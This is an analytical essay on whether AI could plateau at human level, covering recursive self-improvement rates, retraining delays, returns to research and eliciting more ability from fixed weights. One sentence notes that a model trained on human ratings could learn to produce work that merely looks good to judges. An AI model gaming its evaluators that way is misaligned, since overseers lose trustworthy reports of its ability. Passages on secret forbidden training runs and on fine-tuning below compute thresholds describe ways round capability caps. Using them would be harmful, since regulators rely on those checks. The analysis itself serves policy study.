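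*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years at the low end of that range, and fewer than 30 after two years at the high end. Regulators would therefore also have to keep lowering the legal limit on training runs and watch ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working.

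## How long each round of improvement takes

The growth equation models AI research as a continuous process in which every better algorithm immediately adds AI researchers. In practice, an improvement helps find the next one only after a company has built it into a working model and put that model to work on research. Ord calls this delay the *generation time*, a term that comes partly from the study of epidemics, where it means the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

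Generation time is how long people have between one model and its successor. Doubling time measures how fast ability is rising, so it also depends on how large each improvement is. A loop that doubles an AI's ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but half the generation time.

### From an idea to the next model

A round starts when researchers have an idea and write the code for it. They test the idea in experiments, and if it works they build it into the final training run of the next model. After post-training, the company tests the model for ability and safety. The round ends when the new model starts doing research, which can happen within days, on the same chips that trained it.

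In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson compared the three-month final training run with the one-to-two-year gap between leading models. The table splits a hypothetical one-year round into steps. Only the length of the training run comes from Davidson, and the other figures illustrate how each step responds to faster researchers.

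| Step | With human researchers | With AI researchers 100 times as fast | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and code | 4 months | 1 day | Almost nothing |
| Experiments | 3 months | 2 months | Waiting for chips |
| Final training run | 3 months | 3 months | Chip time |
| Post-training | 1 month | 2 weeks | Chip time for practice tasks |
| Testing | 1 month | 2 weeks | Running the tests, human review |
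| Whole round | 12 months | About 6 months | |

Researchers who work 100 times as fast only halve the length of this round. Companies can shorten the rest with more chips or more efficient algorithms, and they can start work on the next model while the current one trains. But an idea researchers have halfway through a training run usually has to wait for the next run. Testing is different because people decide how long it lasts. If a law required a month of outside testing before a company could use a new model for research, every round would take at least a month, however clever the AI was.

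Ord's examples of other feedback loops range from seconds, for an AI redesigning its supporting software, to decades, for inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

### Why growth to infinity needs ever shorter rounds

When r is above 1, the growth equation has software reaching infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this depends on improvements feeding back continuously. If they come in rounds instead, the equation becomes

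A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where A_n is the level of software after n rounds and f(A_n) is the gain from the next one.

If each round takes one month and adds the square of the current level, A, then A grows from 1 to 2 after one month, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. It is about 10 trillion after six months and has more than 800 digits after a year. A grows faster than any exponential, but it is always finite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. If growth is continuous instead, with dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity exactly one month from the same start.

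The difference is not very reassuring in practice, because this hypothetical AI would reach Davidson and Houlden's ceiling, 6 to 16 factors of ten away, in five to seven months.

Now suppose the first round takes one month and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, infinitely many rounds fit into two months, and A reaches infinity even if each round adds only 1. The tenth round ends about 84 minutes before the two months are up, and the twentieth about five seconds before, when A is still only 21. The twenty-first round, including its experiments, training run and tests, would have to take about two and a half seconds.

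Ord calls this requirement on the generation time the Zeno condition. Rounds have to shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and many ways of shrinking are too slow. If rounds took one month, then half a month, a third, a quarter and so on, a company could complete about 91,000 in the first year, but infinitely many would still take an infinite amount of time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets the condition. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

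Growth can also outrun every exponential without reaching infinity in a smooth model. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A · log A

Here the growth rate is log A, so it rises with A. If A starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three, but it never becomes infinite. A could grow this way if it were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn from each other. Ord acknowledges that duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily change this pattern. Faster-than-exponential growth that never becomes infinite is a narrow special case in smooth models, but it is the only kind possible when rounds have a fixed length.

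Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could get arbitrarily short, so he expects a fast period to end in stages. At first, human research drives steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, as long as each round still multiplies ability by about the same factor. Eventually ability approaches some limit and levels off. These limits would not make the process safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

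### How much retraining slows an explosion

Davidson estimates that software has to double very roughly five times before the pace of progress doubles. The growth equation gives the same number when λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the example in which r was 1.4. Retraining raises the number to six, because five doublings make the research twice as fast and the company uses the sixth to halve the training time, by training an equally capable model with half the compute. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% more software progress.

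In that calculation, companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Davidson also simulated a sudden takeover, in which software is already improving about ten times faster than it was in 2025 while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity in the simulation. The bottom row also starts from a faster pace.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
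|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes more than three times as long as it would without retraining. The gradual case looks closer to what is happening. METR estimates that Anthropic already improves its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that companies will see the speed-up coming and have a reason to shorten their runs early. Both calculations also assume that training runs can shrink without limit, so they overstate the speed near the end if Ord is right that there is a minimum length. On the other hand, they leave out improvements that need no retraining, such as more efficient ways to run a finished model.

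A cap on ability could make rounds even shorter. A company barred from building a more capable model could use every efficiency gain to train equally capable ones faster. If algorithms improved threefold a year, and the company could still spread the work over the same number of chips, a 100-day run would take about 33 days after one year and 4 days after three. A breach late in the plateau would then unfold much faster than one at the start.

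New techniques may add a step to each round. Today's models understand the Transformer largely because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, it will have to write that material itself, possibly millions of worked examples, before its successors can use the new method well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this the "paradigm tax" and argues that it lengthens rounds but does not stop each from being shorter than the last, since every new technique starts with the same handicap.

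That works if the tax lengthens every round by about the same proportion. But if producing and checking the material always took at least two weeks, however good the AI, no round could be shorter than that.

### Whether AI has to wait for retraining to learn

Retraining may cause a longer delay than these models allow for. Current AI systems acquire deep new skills mainly through reinforcement learning, when a company trains the next version. A finished system can use instructions and notes that it reads during a task (in-context learning), but some skills need practice. A system that had never trained on chess would not become a strong player by reading its own notes on the game. Some sceptics of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a long pause, conclude that AI could think 100 times faster than people without doing original research any faster, because it would have to wait for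 retraining whenever the research required a new skill.

Suppose a project takes a person four months of work with familiar skills, plus two months to master a new one. An AI would do the familiar work in a little over a day, then wait three months to learn the new skill in the next training run, so it would finish only about twice as fast as the person. If the project needed three new skills, each building on the last, the person would take ten months and the AI nine.

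The argument applies best to skills that nobody can foresee. One training run can teach many skills at once, so a company could prepare the next model for everything its researchers expect to need. AI could also write the practice tasks. The waiting adds up only when researchers can't tell which skill is needed next until the model has learned the previous one, which may be common in the most original research.

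Learning during use could remove much of the delay. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes one way to do it. After a long session at work, a model with the whole session in its context can do things it could not do at the start. The company then trains the model to make the same predictions without the session in its context, which stores what it learned in its weights. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside a user for a week and then, if the user approves, absorb what it has learned. The generation time for skills learned this way would be about a week.

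The main obstacle is that a model needs far more examples than a person does to learn something by changing its weights. Patel points to the code editor Cursor, which keeps updating a model that predicts programmers' next edits, but the model learns this one task from over 400 million requests a day. A more speculative remedy is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its work and practises there. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, already learns in a similar way. It would probably beat a human novice after two hours each on an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. Most jobs, though, are much harder to simulate.

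In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described models in use as "largely static". It proposed a "sleep phase" in which a model takes in new knowledge without overwriting what it already knows.

Current agents can also keep files and records between tasks while their weights stay fixed, but this has helped them start faster more than it has improved their final results. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five leading AI agents series of related machine-learning tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its experience from earlier tasks, and another started each task without it. On a 100-point scale, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Because the tasks were short, the experiment is weak evidence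 about skills that take weeks to build.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer sequences of work. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Its failures may be due to hard assignments as well as poor learning, so these results are weaker evidence of how well it learns than a comparison between copies with and without experience.

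### What the length of a round means for a plateau

A slow cycle gives people time to notice and respond when somebody breaks a cap. Suppose a company secretly starts building a forbidden model, and inspectors need six weeks to find and stop the project. If training takes 100 days, the company will not have finished the model by then, but if a whole round takes a week, it will have finished six models, each of which helped build the next.

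Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning. Inspectors enforcing a cap would learn from those reports how quickly they have to act. Growth rates are harder to interpret. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would expect it to reach infinity in a finite time, but the same pattern could continue forever without doing so. Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about how growth works, no measurement over a limited period can settle whether it will.

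Long rounds also have a disadvantage, because each new model can be a bigger step up from the last. Ord warns that large jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. A single training run might take AI from below the ceiling to well above it. Testers would find out only afterwards unless they examined the model during the run.

Ability would also keep rising at the slower pace. If each round took 100 days and made software 50% more efficient, efficiency would rise about 4.4-fold in a year and 1,600-fold in five years. People would have 100 days to respond to each new model, but they would have to block about eighteen gains in those five years to keep AI at human level.

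## Whether research ideas run out fast enough for a plateau to hold

Chip shortages and long training runs can slow AI research, but software keeps improving despite both. A plateau would hold without enforcement only if good ideas became so scarce that even millions of AI researchers found almost nothing to add.

Economists have good evidence that ideas get scarcer, and the best-known example is the computer chip. Since the 1970s, engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Chan and colleagues point to the same pattern in agriculture and drug development.

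Yet the chip example is compatible with explosive growth. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled around 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives returns to research, r, of nearly 5. If the product could do the research itself, progress would accelerate at any r above 1. Chip progress didn't accelerate this way because people still had to design the chips.

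The value of 5 for r also depends on measuring chip progress by transistor count. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, r would be about 2.4. Economists have found diminishing returns in nearly every field they have studied, so the question for AI is how quickly returns diminish compared with the growth in AI labour.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI research were fully automated, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly, unless AI progress stops before AI can do useful research.

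### Estimates of r for AI software

To estimate r for software, researchers compare how fast efficiency has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho did this in 2024, and both of Forethought's papers on a software explosion draw heavily on their estimates. In the first of those papers, from Forethought in 2025, Eth and Davidson collected measurements of how long efficiency takes to double:

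| Area | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training | 16 months |
| Language translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| The board game Go, training | 4 months |
| Language models, training | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Language models, running costs | 3.6 months |
| Algorithms outside AI, on large problems | Under a year for a quarter, 1 to 3 years for a quarter, almost no gain for close to half |

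For language models, Eth and Davidson settle on about six months. The training figure probably understates the pace of progress because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The running-cost figure probably overstates it because it also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

Efficiency that doubles every six months rises fourfold a year, so r is above 1 if research effort grows more slowly than that. Eth and Davidson find that it probably does, measuring effort by the number of human researchers in the field.

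The margin of error is wide enough to reverse the answer. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently doubled about every nine and a half months. Dividing that by the 8-month doubling time for training efficiency gives an r of about 1.2, but the ends of the interval, 5 and 14 months, give 1.9 and 0.7. The comparison is rough because the efficiency data run from 2012 to 2023 and the staff data start in late 2022.

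Other estimates are similar. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. But Ho and Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that a large share of research depends on compute. On fixed hardware, this would cut the values to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden adjust for limited compute and for AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous. They use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimate a probability of about 60% that progress will accelerate after full automation. That probability depends almost entirely on the ends of the range. They spread probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1, the threshold for acceleration. A range of 0.3 to 2.5 would give 43% by the same method.

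Research effort is the hardest part to measure. The definition of r uses cumulative effort, so the estimate depends on how much work people had done before the data begin. Suppose researchers put 900 years of work into a field during the period studied, and software efficiency doubled four times. If they had already done 100 years of work, cumulative effort rose tenfold and r is about 1.2. If they had done 300, effort rose only fourfold and r is 2. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much earlier work on statistics, graphics chips or neuroscience should count as research on language models.

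Counting people also treats them as equally useful. A company that doubled its staff by hiring beginners would seem to have doubled its research effort, and its r would look lower than it was. If each researcher has more chips every year, r looks too high, because some of the progress comes from an uncounted input. Since 2025 AI has also done a growing part of the work, which a headcount leaves out.

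Chan and colleagues say that a better estimate needs data on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the same figures, along with how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances AI produces. Only the companies have this information, and until they release it, the evidence fits an r somewhat below 1 about as well as one somewhat above 1.

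### The argument that the loop is too weak

Some critics think the feedback loop is well short of what an explosion needs. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons:

- Data from OpenAI show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
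- Each increase in AI ability should buy a smaller speed-up in research than the last.
- Faster progress will therefore take exponentially more compute and money.
- AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress took more research spending than the one before. They concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

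Later evidence weakens the last of Naam's points, which dates from September 2026. In November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The size of the shortfall is also open to dispute. Naam's chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who calculated that research productivity rises 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against a threshold of 15%. On those figures the loop needs to be about 1.7 times stronger, not 5 to 10 times. Cunningham and colleagues also say the loop appears to be strengthening.

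Rising costs are also weaker evidence about self-improvement than they seem. Suppose each further point on an index of test scores takes 15% more research than the last. A chart of points against spending would show steep diminishing returns. If each point also makes AI researchers 20% more productive, every point arrives sooner than the one before, but if the gain is only 10%, every point takes longer. The chart would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart also requires knowing how much each point speeds up research.

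Naam's argument is better evidence against a sudden explosion than for a plateau. Naam still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". Smith, who introduced Naam's essay, thought AI would probably soon far exceed human ability in most or all areas even without an explosion.

### Whether progress is already levelling off

Slowing growth in AI's abilities would be a direct sign of a natural plateau. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete, and put the turning point in mid-2025. An S-curve rises faster and faster until its turning point, then more and more slowly towards a ceiling. In its standard form, the logistic curve, the turning point is at half the height of the ceiling, so if mid-2025 was the turning point, time horizons could at most double from their level then.

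Later measurements don't fit that forecast. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen faster after October 2025 than before. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the index itself, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

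The index is not a time horizon, and METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models, so these results don't disprove the S-curve directly. Still, if AI had passed its turning point in mid-2025, test scores should have shown some sign of it by the end of 2026.

The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to find in advance. A logistic curve grows more slowly than an exponential by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling it grows 1% more slowly, which no AI benchmark could detect, and even at 10% the difference would be too small to tell from noise. By the time the bend is obvious, the ceiling is only a few times higher than the current level.

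Progress may also be a series of S-curves. According to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), each breakthrough from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, to large language models raised the number of ideas the field could support, but researchers then used up those ideas faster than after the previous breakthrough. This is some of the best support for a plateau that arises by itself, since a field could stall for a long time between breakthroughs.

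The paper also gives a reason why the next breakthrough might take longer. Most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for decades, while a minority kept working on them. If breakthroughs come from combining ideas from outside the current approach, a field that abandons every alternative may lose the ideas it needs next.

Human-level AI could ease or worsen the shortage of research ideas. Developers could assign a thousand copies to revive neglected approaches, which no company would pay people to do today. But the copies learn from the same material and may favour the same ideas. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares such a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own speaker, and says that improvement needs varied input.

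### Slow research and slow effects on society

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks AI research will be hard to automate. His April 2025 article *State of play of AI progress* starts with the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that further progress gets harder as scientists learn more about intelligence. GPT-4 answered every question with a single set of weights, while later versions of ChatGPT also needed search, memory and the ability to run code. Lambert expects each extra layer to make the next improvement smaller.

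Much AI research also depends on inspecting data, building intuition and trying things without a clear reason. Lambert's team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved their model's mathematics. They call this a lucky find rather than something a program could have searched for. AI is good at raising a score through rapid trial and error, but Lambert doubts that this would have led anyone to train GPT-3.

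In 2025 Lambert saw no sign that language models were on a path like that of AlphaGo, which became far better than any person at Go. That view has not held up, since by late 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and researchers can check the results. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The comparison is weaker for research that needs large training runs, because checking a proof costs far less than training a model.

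A comment under Lambert's essay raises an objection that matters more for the plateau question. The commenter agrees that messy research is hard to automate, and cites the *AI 2027* forecast that people working without AI's help would need about five years to get from AI that codes better than any person to AI that does all research better. But the forecast concerns what happens once AI can do the messy parts too. The obstacles Lambert describes mainly delay the arrival of human-level AI. They are weaker evidence about what happens afterward, because human-level AI could by definition do the messy research about as well as professionals.

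Lambert's later argument does apply at that point. *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, predicts that the more compute and agents a company adds, the more loss and repetition it will see. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord has measured something like this for swarms, groups of AI agents that work on a task together. Ten times as many agents achieve only 3 to 5 times as much. In the growth equation, that puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a thousandfold increase in agents would make research roughly 30 to 125 times as fast.

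If human researchers lose less from working in parallel than AI agents do, estimates of r based on human history are too high for AI. If λ is 0.7 for people and 0.5 for AI, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.86, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. But the tasks in tests of parallel AI agents are much shorter than research projects, and Ord, who had hoped the loss would be larger, concluded that swarms of agents make an explosion more likely.

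In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive at the pace at which people and organisations change, a view that is easy to mistake for a prediction of a plateau. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for errors and win over its patients. Chan and colleagues similarly note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it has to wait for experiments, materials and regulators.

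Slow adoption would not keep AI at human level. Hospitals and schools might take years to adopt new systems, but AI companies could use them for their own research within days. Slow adoption could also hide the end of a plateau, because the public would see little change while the best systems moved far ahead.

The one part of their essay that bears on ability describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. If the gap persists, AI could become far better than people at checkable tasks and stay near or below human level at open-ended ones.

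### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling on software 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can do all AI research. They assume that training that system takes 10^28 operations and that human learning is about 10,000 times as efficient, which accounts for the first four factors of ten. The rest comes from gains beyond human learning, such as better data and better learning algorithms. They call the size of these gains a massive uncertainty.

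In their model, r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. From a starting r of 1.2, their middle value, progress therefore accelerates for only the first sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings. Software progress stops accelerating after a tenfold gain with the nearest ceiling and after a gain of about 460-fold with the farthest.

Most of the improvement comes after that point. Even with the nearest ceiling, a million-fold gain, software improves about 1,000-fold in under four months and about 100,000-fold in a year if automation initially makes software progress eight times its recent pace and each doubling of AI labour makes progress about 27% faster. Progress then levels off, and the last doubling takes about 11 years, but by then AI is far above where it started.

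Software improves more slowly with a starting r of 0.4, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, gaining about 100-fold in the first year and only about fivefold more over the next three. They count each tenfold gain as about a year of recent AI progress from all causes, so the best systems would gain about two years of progress in the first year, before the three slower years that people might reasonably call a plateau.

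Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years' progress within one year at 60%, and within four months at about 40%. They give more than ten years' progress in one year only a 20% chance, because that would require the limit on software to be more than ten factors of ten away and returns to stay high until software gets close to it. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, they suggest that a million-fold gain could turn 30,000 expert-level AIs into 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking four times as fast.

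The model has important gaps. It assumes that each doubling of efficiency will keep improving ability by as much as it has recently, and it leaves out the possibility that today's methods will stop working soon after AI can do the research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithms could keep getting more efficient while ability stayed flat, if models hit a hard limit on what they can do. For a natural plateau at human level, something like that would have to keep the gain in effective compute below about tenfold, or make larger gains useless.

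### Why a limit might fall at human level

The brain is evidence that efficiency would not reach its limit when AI first reaches human level. If human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as AI training, then even software that could never beat the brain could still become much more efficient. Developers could use the computing power this saved to run many more systems of the same quality, which would itself raise research output. The argument assumes that chips can imitate whatever makes the brain efficient, but a limit exactly at the first human-level system would be a remarkable coincidence, unless something about people caused it.

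AI might plateau at human level because models depend on human writing and demonstrations. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for AI that is better than they are. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. These are good reasons to expect AI that learns by imitation to level off near the best human work. AI has already avoided this limit in mathematics and programming, because programs can check the answers.

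Human judgement may be a firmer limit. When no program can check an answer, such as whether a research question is worth asking, developers train models on ratings from people or from models that learned from people. Lambert says language models are not much better than humans at judging between responses. If people rate two research plans as equally good, their ratings can't teach a model which is better.

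Even so, this limit would probably be somewhat above the level of human work. Most people can recognise a better novel than they could write, and an editor who can't design an experiment may still spot the best of ten designs. A model that learned to satisfy the best judges every time would outperform any single professional, who does so only some of the time. It could also learn to produce work that only looks good to the judges, and then its scores would keep rising after its real ability stopped improving.

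AI research is less exposed to this limit than most other fields. A company can find out in weeks whether a training method makes a model cheaper to train or better at a set of tasks, whereas it takes decades to judge whether a new constitution was wise. A model with poor judgement would waste experiments, which would matter most if chips were scarce. The company could use the results of its experiments to train the model's judgement, by rewarding it for predicting which ideas will work. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI already makes such predictions more accurately than human experts.

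## How a model with fixed weights can still gain ability

If a company stopped training new models, people could still use better prompts, more tools or longer reasoning to get more ability out of its existing ones without changing their weights. Researchers call this *elicitation*. If a rule held AI at human level by limiting what companies may train, elicitation could raise a model that complied at release some way above that level.

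A model's score on release day is a lower bound on its ability. The weights determine how the model responds to each input, but testers try only some of the possible inputs, with a few tools and a limited budget. Later discoveries can only raise the best known score, because users can go back to the old method if a new one is worse.

### Ways to get more from the same weights

The easiest method is a better prompt, such as one that includes a few solved problems or asks the model to work step by step. Tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code let a model do things it could not do with text alone. Recent models can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to catch mistakes.

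Another method is to make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed (1 − 0.9^10). If its chance is zero, more attempts won't help. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that must pass tests and hard when it is a research plan.

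Supporting software, which developers call a scaffold or harness, combines these methods. It selects what the model sees at each step, runs the model's commands, and shortens the record of earlier work when it gets too long. It can also split a project among many copies of the model. Extra copies mostly save time, though parallel work brings the losses that Ord measured.

### Compute-equivalent gain

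These methods help on different tests, so their benefits are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) made the first systematic comparison by estimating how much extra training compute would give the same improvement as each method.

The *compute-equivalent gain* of an improvement is the factor by which a model's training compute would have to increase to reach the same test score without it. If a new prompt helps as much as training with five times the compute would have, its gain is 5.

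Davidson and colleagues searched published results for small models that beat larger ones thanks to an improvement. They ran no experiments of their own. In one case, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to spot correct solutions, picked one. Together they beat a model with 175 billion weights that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the improvement was worth at least a 26-fold increase in training compute.

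| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Software that explores and compares several solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
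| Web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, gains of 5 and 20 equal roughly 8 and 16 months of progress.

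That comparison is too generous as a measure of general ability. The inventors of a technique usually choose tests that suit it, and a huge gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on the chosen test. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, produced a gain above 3,900 when people rated how well it followed them, but no gain on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combined techniques achieve much less than the product of their separate gains.

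Some of these gains are no longer available to a new model. In 2022, people found that asking models already released to reason step by step improved their scores. Developers now train models to reason this way, so a 2026 model's scores at release already reflect the technique, and asking for it adds little.

### Light further training

Three of the techniques in the table required fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. A strict rule against changing weights would forbid fine-tuning, but inspectors could easily miss it because it uses so little compute. Davidson and colleagues found that it usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

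Teaching models to reason at length began as training of this kind. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. This stage of training has since grown much larger, so the later gains have taken a lot of compute.

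Reinforcement learning can also give a model abilities that better prompts and longer reasoning cannot. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, it lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. A small amount of further training could therefore raise the limit set by the old weights, especially if the model practises on problems it sets itself.

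*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The plan would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23, and developers would have to declare training runs above 10^22. Fine-tuning that used 0.1% as much compute as the largest legal training run would take 10^21 operations, a tenth of the lowest threshold.

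### Whether better supporting software still helps

Supporting software used to make a large difference to how well a model performed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks on a software repair test, depending on the supporting software. The range for the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%.

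Other comparisons still show wide gaps between scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a harder programming test with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points.

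Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked how much of such gaps is chance. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, then repeated the same runs. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating the run with the same harness. On a larger set, the elaborate Claude Code and a minimal harness with a single command-line tool differed by 0.2 points on average across four models.

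Some real effects remained, but they depended on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. It apparently trailed because it didn't continue answers that hit a length limit. A bad connection between harness and test can also produce large gaps. In an earlier experiment that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who used the minimal connection on release day would badly underestimate the model, and anyone who completed it later would seem to have greatly improved the model.

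Ben Sghaier and colleagues came closest to measuring drift directly. They ran one unchanged model in 35 successive releases of the same harness. Its score did not rise significantly, but the number of tokens it used nearly doubled.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found a similar result for time horizons when it compared the companies' own products with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in a METR scaffold, and may have done slightly worse.

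For recent models doing programming, better scaffolds look like a minor source of drift. But the evidence covers only software that already exists, and the wide gaps on GAIA suggest that scaffolds may add more in other kinds of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, so a regulator who tracked only the average could miss a newly solved task that was dangerous.

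### What ten times the inference compute buys

Inference compute gives a clearer gain. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested finished models at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. They gave six models far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they told the models whether each answer was right.

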